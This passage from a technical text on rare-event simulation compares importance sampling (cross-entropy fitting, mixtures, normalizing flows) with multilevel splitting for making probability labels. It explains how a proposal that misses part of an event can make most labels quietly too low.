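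*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) gives an example with 80 biased coins. Each coin lands heads with probability 0.1, and the event is at least 48 heads. The best proposal raises all 80 probabilities to about 0.6, but the probabilities fitted in five rounds of 10,000 draws were widely scattered. A typical label was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, with an estimated relative error of 30%, while the true probability is 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. The label was too low by more than five times its estimated error. Fitting the proposal to 10,000 draws from a Markov chain that stayed inside the event gave a label of 7.96 × 10⁻²⁸. These draws approximately follow q*, so the fit needs no weights. Using ten times as many draws in each fitting round also helped considerably.

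### Reusing the fitting draws

Step 5 discards all the draws from the fitting rounds. This wasted little in the network example, where fitting took 5,000 draws and the final estimate took 100,000. The wasted share can be larger for training labels, which may not need to be so precise. At a = 4, a label with 10% error takes about 450 draws from N(4, 1), so five fitting rounds of 1,000 draws each would use eleven times as many draws as the label itself.

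This is a reason to use the fitting draws in the label as well. Renganathan and Booth combine the draws from all rounds because they want to use only a few hundred runs of a computationally demanding simulator. They weight each draw by the original density divided by the average density of all the proposals at that draw, where each proposal counts in proportion to its number of draws. This prevents huge weights when one round's proposal was poor but another's was good.

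This estimate would be unbiased if the label maker chose all the proposals in advance, but in an adaptive run, later proposals cluster around the hits from earlier rounds. Their density is high at those hits, which lowers the hits' weights and tends to make the label too low. Renganathan and Booth prove that their estimate converges to p as runs accumulate, but it could still be biased after a few hundred runs. A label computed from fresh final draws is unbiased whatever proposal the fitting rounds produced, as long as that proposal covers the event.

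### Mixtures and normalizing flows

A single normal distribution cannot closely match an event with several separate or curved parts. A common alternative is a mixture of normal distributions, in which each component can cover a different part. But a mixture with 16 components and 100 inputs has about 82,000 parameters, and each round in the tests by Lorek and colleagues kept only 5,000 draws. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, reduce the number of parameters by letting each component have a detailed shape in only a few directions. They report consistent gains in sample efficiency on three simulated systems.

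Normalizing flows are even more flexible. A flow is a neural network that transforms draws from a simple distribution, such as a standard normal, through a series of invertible steps. Because the steps are invertible, we can compute exactly how much each one stretches or squeezes space. This gives the density of every output, which we need to compute importance weights. Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023) train a flow to imitate q*. They minimise the reverse divergence, which averages log q(x) − log q*(x) over draws from the proposal q instead of q*, so the training draws come from the flow itself and need no importance weights.

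The reverse divergence is infinite if any draw can miss the event, where q*(x) = 0, so in practice one replaces the event's sharp boundary with a gradual one. It also doesn't directly penalize a proposal for ignoring part of the event, since it measures the fit only where the proposal already puts its draws. *Deep Importance Sampling Using Tensor Trains* (Cui, Dolgov and Scheichl, 2022) instead approximates the square root of q* by products of small matrices, one for each input, and squares the result so that it can't be negative. It then adds a small multiple of a broad distribution to ensure that the proposal covers the whole event.

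### Mixtures with a guaranteed finite variance

Lorek and colleagues prevent infinite variance by requiring each component of the mixture to have more than half the variance of the original distribution in every direction. The proof follows from the bound for a single normal distribution. A mixture's density is at least π_k times that of its k-th component, where π_k is the component's share, so the integral of f²/q is at most 1/π_k times its value for that component alone. One wide component would therefore be enough, but they require all of them to be wide because this is easy to enforce and works for an event of any shape.

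Their method reaches the event in one stage and fits the mixture to it in a second. The first stage raises the threshold as usual but ignores the importance weights, so each round takes little computation. If progress stalls, it temporarily relaxes the floor. The second stage restores the floor and refits the mixture by either the cross-entropy criterion or the reverse divergence. A flow can then refine the result, but the guarantee doesn't cover the flow.

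The table gives the relative errors of labels from 100,000 draws, using six-component mixtures. The naive errors are calculated from 1/√(np), and Lorek and colleagues report the rest.

| Event | Inputs | Naive sampling | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with floor | Two stages, reverse divergence, with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2 | 144% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Extreme value of a polynomial | 40 | 56% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 4.3% |
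| Randomly altered image classifier | 62 | 41% | all labels zero | typically off by a factor of 1.7 | 0.7% |
| Sum of normal inputs | 100 | 21% | all labels zero | typically off by a factor of 65 | 0.6% |

The ordinary cross-entropy method was the most precise of these where it worked, and the floor made it less precise. It failed with 62 or 100 inputs, with or without the floor, and switching to the reverse divergence seems to have fixed this. A reverse fit without a floor had an error of 0.3% on the sum of 100 inputs. On the polynomial its error was 24%, which the floor cut to 3.2%. The floor can therefore prevent large errors, but it doesn't solve the problem of high dimension.

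The two tests with the most inputs are also easier than they look, because both events amount to one normal variable passing a threshold. For the image classifier, the event is a large rise in the network's error after random changes to its weights, but Lorek and colleagues replaced the error with a linear approximation. The two tests therefore provide little evidence about events with curved boundaries in high dimension.

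### One proposal network for many instances

Fitting a separate proposal for each instance is slow. For the sum of 100 inputs, the two-stage method took about 234 seconds to train with the cross-entropy criterion, and the full cross-entropy method with the floor took about 1,570 seconds. At 234 seconds each, 10,000 instances would take 27 days on one machine. The alternative is to train a single network that maps an instance's description to the parameters of its proposal.

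*Amortized Monte Carlo Integration* (2019) tests this on the tails of normal distributions. Each instance has a threshold and a noisy observation of a hidden quantity, and the task is to estimate the probability that the quantity exceeds the threshold, given the observation. The method learns separate proposals for the hits and for the normalising constant, which avoids the limits of self-normalised weights. In one dimension it needed about a thousandth as many samples as the best possible self-normalised estimate. A network trained only to match the distribution of the hidden quantity usually put no samples in the tail.

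*Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026) replaces the refitting step with a network that takes the draws and weights from the current proposal and outputs the next one. Training minimises the divergence between the target and the proposals from every round, so the network can learn to correct a poor initial proposal.

A shared proposal will suit some instances better than others. In the running example, a crude choice is to use N(4.5, 1) for every threshold. A label with 10% error then takes about 990 draws at a = 3, 490 at a = 4, 700 at a = 5 and 2,700 at a = 6. A separate proposal N(a, 1) for each threshold reduces these to 340, 450, 570 and 690. The difference is modest in the middle of the range and grows towards the ends. Narrow proposals work much less well when shared across thresholds. N(4.23, 0.047), the optimum for a = 4, produces a hit at a = 5 only about once in 6,000 draws.

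If every proposal covers its event and each label uses fresh draws, the labels are unbiased even where the network fits poorly, but their relative variance differs between instances. Training usually minimises the average divergence across instances, so the network can fit a small group of unusual instances badly without raising its training loss much. It will also tend to miss the same part of the event for similar instances, which makes their labels too low together. Where the network's proposal produces few hits, the label maker can run a few ordinary cross-entropy rounds starting from that proposal, so only those instances need extra fitting.

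## Labels from multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting computes the label by setting a series of rising thresholds that lead to the rare event and multiplying the probabilities of getting from each one to the next, so it needs neither a proposal nor importance weights. The cross-entropy method also uses rising thresholds, but only to find a proposal. The idea of splitting is about as old as importance sampling. *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time* (Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock, 2021) traces it to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on particles passing through a nuclear shield.

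### A product of larger probabilities

Splitting requires a score function, S, that measures how close a sample is to the event. Suppose the event is S > a, and choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < a. A sample whose score exceeds a also exceeds every lower level, so

p = P(S > L₁) × P(S > L₂ | S > L₁) × … × P(S > a | S > L_last).

In the running example the score is Z. For a = 6, levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75, 5.20 and 5.61 divide p into nine factors of about one tenth. If we could draw 1,000 independent samples for each factor, the product would have a relative error of about 29%. Naive sampling with the same total of 9,000 draws would have a relative error of about 34,000%.

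In practice, we rarely know how to draw independent samples above a level, and we can't place the levels well without already knowing the probabilities. Adaptive multilevel splitting deals with both problems by making new samples from old ones and using the samples to set the levels.

### Removing the lowest sample

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, give a version that raises the level as gradually as possible:

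1. Draw n samples from the original distribution and compute their scores.
2. Find the lowest score, L. If it exceeds the event's threshold, stop.
3. Replace the sample that has this score with a copy of one of the others, picked at random.
4. Move the copy by a random walk that preserves the original distribution, rejecting any step that would take its score to L or below.
5. Add one to the number of removals, J, and return to step 2.

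The label is (1 − 1/n)^J, where J is the number of removals. Each removal discards the lowest of n samples, which leaves roughly a fraction 1 − 1/n of the probability above the previous level.

For standard normal inputs, one step of the random walk replaces x with (x + σW)/√(1 + σ²), where W is a fresh standard normal draw and σ sets the step size. If x is standard normal, so is the result. For other distributions, the Metropolis–Hastings rule proposes a step from x to x′ and accepts it with probability f(x′)/f(x), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. An unknown constant in f cancels, so this method doesn't need the self-normalised weights described earlier. The copy starts where its parent is, so the two become nearly independent only after many steps.

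### The Poisson law of the label

Guyader and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which step 4 produces an independent draw from the original distribution above L. They assume that scores vary continuously, so that no two samples tie.

We transform each score s to T = −log P(S > s). For a random sample, P(S > s) is uniform between 0 and 1, so T has an exponential distribution with mean 1. This distribution is memoryless, so if T exceeds some value, the excess is also exponential with mean 1. The n samples above the current level therefore have independent exponential excesses, and the smallest has mean 1/n. After the replacement, the same is true above the new level.

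On this scale, the level rises in independent exponential steps with mean 1/n, so the removals form a Poisson process with rate n. The event's threshold is at a distance of |log p|, so J has a Poisson distribution with mean n|log p|.

For a Poisson count J with mean λ, the average of s^J is e^(λ(s−1)). Setting s = 1 − 1/n and λ = n|log p| gives e^(−|log p|) = p, so the label (1 − 1/n)^J is unbiased. Setting s = (1 − 1/n)² with the same λ gives the second moment, so the relative variance is p^(−1/n) − 1, or about |log p|/n when n is large.

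The logarithm of the label is J log(1 − 1/n). Its variance is also about |log p|/n, but its mean is about |log p|/(2n) below log p. The geometric mean of many labels is therefore too low even though their ordinary mean is correct, which matters when a learner trains on logarithms. For p = 10⁻⁹, |log p| is 20.7, and the formulas give:

| Samples n | Average removals | Standard deviation of log label | Geometric-mean label | Relative error | Simulator runs at 20 steps per move |
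|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 207 | 1.52 | 67% too low | 260% | 4,200 |
| 100 | 2,070 | 0.46 | 10% too low | 48% | 42,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,700 | 0.14 | 1% too low | 14% | 415,000 |

With n = 100, the mean logarithm of the labels is 0.10 below log p, and about 95% of labels are within a factor of about 2.5 of the true probability. The label maker can estimate this spread from a single run because, unlike the spread in importance sampling, it has a formula that depends only on n and log p.

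Removing several samples at each step lets the label maker simulate their replacements in parallel. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela prove in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2018) that, for large n, the relative variance is still about |log p|/n for any fixed number of samples removed per step.

Another way to work in parallel is to run several small groups and add up their removals. Walter (2014) points out in *Moving Particles* that the total for K groups of n samples has the same Poisson distribution as the count for one group of Kn samples. The label is then (1 − 1/(Kn)) raised to the total number of removals. At p = 10⁻⁹, pooling ten groups of 10 gives a relative error of 48%, the same as one group of 100, while averaging the ten separate labels gives 83%. Pooling relies on the ideal case, though, whereas an average of unbiased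 labels is always unbiased.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Merritt and colleagues used for their labels, raises the level in larger jumps. *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (De, Maute and Doostan, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Each round keeps the highest-scoring fraction ρ of N samples, usually between 10% and 30%, and the lowest score kept becomes the new level. Each kept sample then starts a random walk that stays above that level, and the positions along these walks make up the next N samples. When the level reaches the event, the label is ρ raised to the number of completed rounds, times the fraction of the final samples that are in the event.

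This label has a small bias, which Guyader and colleagues describe as of order 1/N. The bias arises even with perfect moves, because the sample that sets the level also counts as having passed it. If m samples survive each round, the average label is too high by a factor of m/(m − 1) per round. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 10%, this is 1% per round and roughly 8% when the level reaches p = 10⁻⁹. The algorithm above avoids the bias by removing the sample that sets the level.

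Successive positions on a walk are also similar, so N samples carry less information than N independent draws. Walter gives the relative variance as

(log p / log ρ) × (1 + γ)(1 − ρ)/(Nρ),

where γ measures the correlation along the walks. In the same example, the relative error is 28% if γ = 0 and 57% if γ = 3, for about 9,000 simulator runs. Removing one sample at a time with 20 steps per move would allow only about 22 samples for that many runs, giving an error of about 130%. Subset simulation can therefore be the better choice for a small budget, if its walks move freely and the learner can tolerate the bias.

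Setting the levels from the samples need not make the label noisier. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, prove that for large samples the adaptive method is as precise as splitting with optimally placed fixed levels. Their proof covers random-walk moves.

### Imperfect random walks

The Poisson law assumes that every replacement is independent of its parent. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) note in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithms in an Idealized Case* that Metropolis–Hastings moves introduce bias and correlation, which disappear only as the number of steps per move goes to infinity. Without moves, the samples would all become copies of the best initial draw, and the level would never rise above that draw's score.

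The step size matters as much as the number of steps. In the running example, samples above 6 exceed it by about 0.16 on average. Starting from a typical sample, a step with σ = 0.3 stays above 6 about 36% of the time, so 20 attempts almost always move the copy. With σ = 1, only about 1% of steps succeed, and roughly four copies in five are still exact duplicates after 20 attempts. With σ = 0.01, nearly every step succeeds, but 20 steps move the copy by only about 0.04.

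Walter uses σ = 0.3 and 20 steps. He finds that starting a move from a copy of the sample being replaced is particularly harmful, so he avoids this where possible. He tested his version on estimating the probability that a detector finds a watermark in an unmarked file, a problem with 20 inputs and p = 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and on a mechanical oscillator. In each test he divided 1,000 samples into groups of different sizes. The results hardly changed as long as each group had at least ten samples, which suggests a small pool of starting points is enough for problems like these.

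More steps don't help much if the region above the level consists of separate parts. A walk with small steps almost never crosses the gap between them, so the samples stay in the parts they occupied when the region divided. If no samples were in the part that contains most of the event, the label will probably be far too low, and its Poisson error estimate won't account for the missing part.

### Unbiased labels with any score function

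The random walk is unnecessary when the instance is a starting state of a random process. Each sample is then a whole path, and the simulator can make a new path by copying the beginning of an old one and continuing it with fresh random numbers. In the oldest version, which Hodgson and colleagues describe, each path that reaches a fixed level splits into a set number of copies. The resulting label is unbiased but equals zero if no path reaches the next level.

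*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) studies an adaptive version of multilevel splitting that estimates the probability that a process reaches a target set before it returns to a set near its start. Each path's score is the highest value of the score function along it. At each step, the algorithm removes the lowest-scoring paths, copies randomly chosen survivors up to the moment they first exceed the removed paths' level, and simulates the rest of each copy afresh. If it removes K of the n paths in a step, it multiplies the label by (n − K)/n. At the end, it multiplies the label by the fraction of paths that reached the target.

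They prove that this label is unbiased for any score function, any number of paths and any minimum number of removals per step. To see why, give each initial path a weight of 1/n. When copying brings the n − K survivors back up to n paths, multiplying each path's weight by (n − K)/n keeps the survivors' total weight the same. The simulator continues each copy by the process's own rules, so the copy's future has the right distribution given its past. Neither copying nor continuing the paths changes the expected total weight of those that will reach the target, wherever the levels are. The score function can therefore affect the spread of the labels but not their mean. The theorem doesn't cover the random-walk moves of the previous sections.

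Small programming errors can break this result. Because the process moves in discrete time steps, a copy may never rise above the point where it left its parent. If that was also the parent's highest point, the two paths tie, and the algorithm must remove both and count both in K. Bréhier and colleagues tested a version that always removed exactly one path, on a random walk with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Its average label was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², almost a hundred times too low, while the correct version gave the right answer with 10 to 200 paths. The faulty version's error shrinks as the time steps get shorter.

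Even a correct program gives unbiased estimates only for the process it simulates. If the real process runs in continuous time, the simulation may miss level crossings that happen between time steps, which gives all the labels a shared bias. Hodgson and colleagues avoid this bias for some processes by simulating paths to within a guaranteed tolerance and refining each path until they can tell whether it crossed the level.

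### The cost of a poor score function

Bréhier and colleagues also tested how much the score function matters. In their main example, a particle moves at random in a landscape with two valleys, joined by an upper and a lower channel. The event occurs if the particle reaches the far valley before falling back into the near one. At the lowest of the three temperatures in their main comparison, p is about 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and the upper channel accounts for about three quarters of it. They made six million labels with each of three score functions, using 100 paths per label.

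One score function was the particle's horizontal position, a natural measure of progress from left to right. About 8% of these labels were zero. Of the non-zero labels, 99% came from runs in which only the lower channel led to the target, and these averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of p. About one in 2,500 came from runs in which only the upper channel led to the target, and these averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times p. A training set of 10,000 labels would contain about four of these high values, and nearly all the rest would be too low.

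Distance from the near valley was a much better score function than horizontal position. The non-zero runs divided about equally between the channels, and their labels averaged 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the upper channel and 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for the lower. The largest 1,000 of the six million labels accounted for about a quarter of the overall mean, compared with more than three quarters when the score was horizontal position. The share of zeros is a poor guide to the quality of a score function, since 38% of the labels were zero even with this better one. These zeros arose because paths in the upper channel tended to get stuck in a shallow dip just short of the final level.

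The difficulty seems to come from having several routes rather than from rarity itself. In another landscape, which had a single route, four score functions gave similarly precise labels. When Bréhier and colleagues added a second route, the labels from horizontal position became much noisier than those from the other three. They conclude that a good score function keeps the relative likelihood of the routes about the same at every level. Horizontal position does not do this in the main example, because it favours the lower channel at early levels and the algorithm deletes most of the paths that would have used the upper one. The committor would be a good score function, but it is the function the learner is trying to find.

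Correct labels have the same mean under every score function, so Bréhier and colleagues recommend trying several functions and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. This would take too much computation for every instance in a training set, but a label maker could do it for a few. However, at a still lower temperature, the intervals for the three score functions did not all overlap even after six million runs each.

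### Comparison with importance sampling

The table gives a rough comparison of computation for the running example. It shows the average number of simulator runs needed for a label with 10% relative error, assuming that 20 steps are enough to make each replacement independent.

| Threshold a | Naive sampling | Splitting | Importance sampling from N(a, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 × 10⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁴ | 340 |
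| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁵ | 450 |
| 5 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 570 |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 8.7 × 10⁵ | 690 |

Splitting becomes more efficient than naive sampling below a probability of around one in a thousand, as Walter also finds. The computation per label grows only as the square of log p, because a relative error of η takes about |log p|/η² samples and each sample needs about |log p| replacements. But at a = 6, importance sampling with a good proposal needs about a thousandth as many runs as splitting, so there is little reason to use splitting when such a proposal is available.

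Splitting is more attractive when nobody knows a good proposal. Its ideal error depends on p and n but not on the number of inputs. The number of inputs affects the actual error only by changing how quickly the random walk moves away from its starting point. Splitting also has no importance weights to multiply across the inputs. For a random process, it doesn't need the density of a path, only a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

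In the ideal case, the labels' noise is mild on a logarithmic scale and has a known size, and their variance is always finite. Importance sampling with a thin-tailed proposal can't guarantee finite variance. These advantages depend on the score function and the moves, however. In the two-channel example, the labels are usually too low and occasionally thousands of times too high, much like those from a proposal that misses most of the event.

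Splitting, like the cross-entropy method, needs a score that rises gradually towards the event, but importance sampling with a proposal chosen in advance does not.

The remaining drawback of splitting is that its steps must happen in order. At p = 10⁻⁹ with n = 100, one label takes about 41,000 simulator runs after the initial draws, nearly all in sequence if the algorithm removes one sample at a time. If each run takes a second, the label takes over eleven hours, however many processors are available. By contrast, importance sampling can make all its draws at once. The delay matters less for a large training set, because splitting can run on thousands of instances in parallel.

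A short splitting run can also supply hits for fitting an importance sampling proposal, even if the run's own label would be too noisy to use. In the ideal case, splitting takes about 21 replacements on average to move a single sample into an event with p = 10⁻⁹, while naive sampling takes an average of a billion draws to hit it once.

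## When most labels fall below the true probability

The average of an unbiased label may depend on draws so improbable that no training set will contain one. Every label in the set is then too low, even though its measured error may be small.

### Half of the event

The event |Z| > 4 with the proposal N(4, 1) was an earlier example of the cross-entropy method failing. The event's two halves are equally likely, and its true probability p is 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. The labels are unbiased, but nearly all of them are about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of the upper half alone.

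A draw from N(4, 1) lands in the lower half with probability 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Such a draw has a weight of at least e²⁴, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and its average weight is about 5.1 × 10¹⁰. Multiplying this average by the probability of the draw gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, the missing half of the true probability. If each label is made from 1,000 draws, only about one label in 1.6 trillion would include such a draw, and that label would be at least 26 million.

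A training set of 10,000 labels uses ten million draws, and the chance that any of them lands in the lower half of the event is about six in a billion. All the labels will be close to half of p, with a scatter of about 7%. More labels would average out the scatter but not the factor of two. If the label maker uses N(a, 1) for every event |Z| > a, the learner will predict about half the true probability at every threshold. Testing it on held-out labels won't reveal the error, because those labels are also too low by half.

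Labels can be very skewed without being this misleading. Suppose the event is Z > 4 but the proposal is N(8, 1), which is centred too far out. Most of the event's probability lies just above 4, where few draws land, so a typical label from 1,000 draws is about 6% of p. About six labels in seven are too low. The others come from runs that include a draw close to 4, and they can be up to 30 times too high. A training set of 10,000 labels would have more than a thousand of these high labels, and its average would be within a few percent of p. The training set therefore contains enough high labels to offset the low ones, but how much they correct the learner's estimates depends on the training loss.

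### A small measured error

Label makers usually estimate a label's error from the spread of its weighted draws. For |Z| > 4 and 1,000 draws from N(4, 1), that spread implies a relative error of about 7%, which is correct for the upper tail, Z > 4. But draws with Z < −4 almost never occur, so the label leaves out the lower tail and the true probability is about 15 standard errors above it. The actual relative variance per draw is 1.1 × 10¹⁵, about 70 billion times that of naive sampling, and almost all of it comes from those rare draws.

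Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. Their event is that Z is above γ or below −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3, and their proposal is N(γ, 1). As γ rises, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate is almost always close to the probability that Z is above γ, leaving out the lower part of the event, and the measured relative variance is only of order γ. The conference version, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021), had a much looser bound on the measured relative variance, proportional to the square of the number of draws. Both papers are about testing systems such as self-driving cars, where an estimate that is too low makes a car look safer than it is.

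The table applies the theorem to the event that Z is above 4 or below −b. All the labels come from 1,000 draws from N(4, 1).

| Lower threshold b | True probability p | Typical label as a share of p | Measured relative error | Average draws needed to land below −b once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% | 7% | 6 × 10³² |
| 5 | 3.20 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 7% | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4.5 | 3.51 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 7% | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
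| 4 | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 50% | 7% | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3.5 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% | 7% | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 3 | 1.38 × 10⁻³ | 2.3% | 7% | 8 × 10¹¹ |

The typical label is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ in every row. If b were an input to a model trained on these labels, the model's predictions would not change with b, although p rises 43-fold as b falls from 5 to 3. In the last row, the proposal covers the less likely part of the event and misses the more likely part. Naive sampling would do better there, since 1,000 draws from the original distribution would probably include one below −3.

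Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method and splitting carry the same risk of hidden underestimation.

### Rarer events give less warning

*An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (Balsubramani, 2026) gives an example in which the warning signs disappear as the event gets rarer. The event is that some letter makes up at least half of a random sequence of n letters from a four-letter alphabet. It has four equally likely parts, one for each letter. The proposal favours one part by giving the first letter a probability of one half and each of the others one sixth. Each estimate uses 40,000 sequences.

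From n = 40 upwards, the estimates are a quarter of the exact probability, yet their measured relative error is only about 1%. At n = 20 and n = 30, one estimate is too low and the other too high, and the measured errors are much larger because a few sequences from the other parts have very large weights. These sequences become rarer as n grows. By the binomial distribution, a run of 40,000 sequences contains on average about 72 from the other three parts at n = 20, three at n = 30, 0.15 at n = 40 and 0.0003 at n = 60. For the rarer events, a typical run therefore shows no sign that anything is missing. A mixture of four proposals, one for each part, came within 2% of the exact value at every n tested, up to n = 160, where the probability is 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

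*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* gives a theory of importance sampling runs whose estimates usually fall below the true probability p. With too few draws, importance sampling in effect estimates the probability of only the part of the event that the draws reach. More draws reach more of the event, so the typical estimate rises towards p. The measured variance is misleading because the draws that contribute most to the true variance are often not the ones that contribute most to the mean. A run can be long enough to sample the draws that dominate the mean but too short to sample those that dominate the variance, so its measured variance is temporarily small. Stopping once the measured error falls to a target may therefore end the run too early.

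The same analysis shows that accuracy can improve, stall and then improve again as the number of draws grows. Suppose the event is that Z is above 4 or below −4.8, and the proposal is again N(4, 1). The lower part contributes 2.4% of p. The random error falls to 2.4% after about 7,500 draws. From then on, most of the error comes from the missing lower part, and further draws barely help until there are around 10¹⁸ of them. But naive sampling would need about 50 million draws to reach a 2.4% error, so if fewer draws are available, N(4, 1) is still the better choice, despite its enormous variance.

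### Regions that can be left out

Finding every part of an event can take much longer than sampling it. In *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. They search for dominating points, each of which is the most likely point in one part of the event. Finding the first 100 for a single image took a week. At that rate, 10,000 images would take almost 200 years on one machine.

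They argue that most of these points are unnecessary. Their definition of efficiency doesn't involve the variance. They call an estimator probabilistically efficient if it is close to p with high probability while the number of draws grows more slowly than any power of 1/p. The event can be divided into a major part that the proposal covers well and a minor part that it neglects. The estimator qualifies if both the minor part's share of p and the expected number of draws that land there go to zero as the event gets rarer. The typical error is then at most the minor part's share of p plus the ordinary sampling error of the major part. Under standard assumptions about light-tailed distributions, centring the proposal on the single most likely point of the event is enough. If several points tie, the proposal must be a mixture that covers all of them.

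In the b = 8 row of the table above, the missed part is only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of p, so practically every label is as accurate as its measured error suggests. Yet the relative variance per draw is 2.8 × 10¹¹, about nine million times that of naive sampling, so a label maker who judged proposals by their true variance would reject this proposal. At b = 4 the two parts are equal, so the theorem requires both.

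Bai and colleagues also support their argument with experiments. In the digit test, proposals with between 1 and 41 dominating points gave nearly the same estimates, which agreed with naive sampling wherever it was feasible. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals. In another test, the event was a ten-step random walk exceeding a threshold at some step. One dominating point gave an estimate of 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, and all ten gave 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with a confidence interval about twice as wide. The other nine points' regions contributed about 15% of p. The one-point proposal still worked because those regions were close enough to receive about 0.4% of its draws, so its success is weak evidence for ignoring regions that are far away.

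The theorem describes the limit as events become ever rarer, so for any particular event the neglected part could still be a large share of p. The draws look the same in every row of the table, so the label maker needs some independent reason to think the neglected part is small. Bai and colleagues accept that including all the dominating points is safer when they can be found.

The requirements are stricter for a training set than for a single label. The neglected part must receive practically no draws across the whole set. If each label has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a stray draw with an enormous weight, a set of 10,000 labels will have about ten such outliers. The neglected share must also be small for every instance, or the learned estimator will miss changes in p that come from changes in that share.

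### Checks and repairs that use the weights

One standard way to detect bad weights is to compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the hits' weights divided by the sum of their squared weights. It is roughly the number of equally weighted hits that would give the same precision. For Z > 4 and 1,000 draws from N(8, 1), it is typically between 1 and 2 because a single draw provides most of the label, which is a clear sign that the label is unreliable. For 1,000 draws from N(4, 1), it is about 180, whether the event is Z > 4 or |Z| > 4.

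The Pareto diagnostic fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible model of tails, to the largest weights and estimates its shape parameter k. The variance of the weights is infinite if k is one half or more, and the mean is infinite if k is one or more. A common rule is to distrust a label if k exceeds about 0.7. The diagnostic can detect the thin-tailed normal proposals that the cross-entropy method tends to produce, but only if the run is long enough to include draws from the tail. With the proposal N(4, 1), no draw above 4 can have a weight over 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate of k is therefore negative, which suggests very well-behaved weights, even when the label is half of p.

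Truncation replaces every weight above some cap with the cap itself. This limits the variance but always biases the label downwards. The bias can be a small price to pay. For the cross-entropy proposal fitted to Z > 4, capping the weights at 32 times p makes the infinite variance finite and lowers the average label by only about half a percent. (In practice the label maker would have to set the cap from an estimate of p.)

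For the event |Z| > 4 and the proposal N(4, 1), a cap of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ would not change any label we could expect to see. It would only lower the extremely rare labels that make the average correct. The labels would then be formally biased, because their average over infinitely many repetitions would fall from p to p/2.

Pareto smoothing replaces the largest weights with evenly spaced quantiles of a fitted Pareto distribution, which usually causes less bias than a cap if the distribution fits well. But the fit extrapolates from the weights of draws that occurred. In this example, the weights in the lower half are nearly 10¹⁴ times the largest weight in the upper half, and draws from the upper half give no evidence that these larger weights exist.

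No refinement of these methods can fix the problem. In a typical run from N(4, 1), the events Z > 4 and |Z| > 4 occur on the same draws with the same weights, so any statistic computed from the run has the same value for both. A check that accepts the correct label for Z > 4 must also accept the label for |Z| > 4, which is half the true probability.

Including the draws that missed the event does not help detect a missing region. The weights of all the draws should average 1, but for 1,000 draws from N(4, 1) their average is usually below one half, which is why self-normalised labels failed with this proposal. This is equally true when the event is Z > 4, for which the ordinary label is fine. To reveal a missing region as small as the lower half of |Z| > 4, the average would have to be accurate to about three parts in 100,000.

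### Sampling and searching elsewhere

Detecting a missed region takes new simulations or an assumption about the event. Once the regions are known, covering them can be easy. For example, sampling from an equal mixture of N(4, 1) and N(−4, 1) to estimate P(|Z| > 4) gives a relative variance per draw of about 4.5, the same as sampling from N(4, 1) alone to estimate P(Z > 4).

If the regions are unknown, one option is a defensive proposal, such as the earlier mixture that takes half its draws from N(0, 1) and half from N(4, 1). Under this mixture, a draw below −4 has a weight of about 2 instead of tens of billions, and about 1.6% of labels made from 1,000 draws include such a draw. Those labels are about 32 times too high, while the others are still about half of p. A training set of 10,000 labels would contain around 160 of the high ones, enough to bring the overall average to within about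 4% of p. Anyone who checked the outliers would also notice the problem. Truncating the weights at the level of ordinary hits would remove this correction.

For |Z| > 6, however, the five million draws from N(0, 1) in such a training set have only about a 0.5% chance of including a value below −6. According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, a mixture is about as accurate as the better of its components when events are very rare, so adding the original distribution helps only when there are enough draws for naive sampling to become more accurate than the other proposal.

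Another option is to search for hits without the proposal, for instance by running an optimiser from many starting points or repeating a splitting run with a different score function. Simulating a milder version of the event can also help. Among 100,000 naive draws, about 270 have |Z| > 3, and about half of those are negative, so the second region is obvious. This works only if the regions of the rare event extend regions of the milder one. A hit in a new place proves that the proposal needs another component, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the label is complete.

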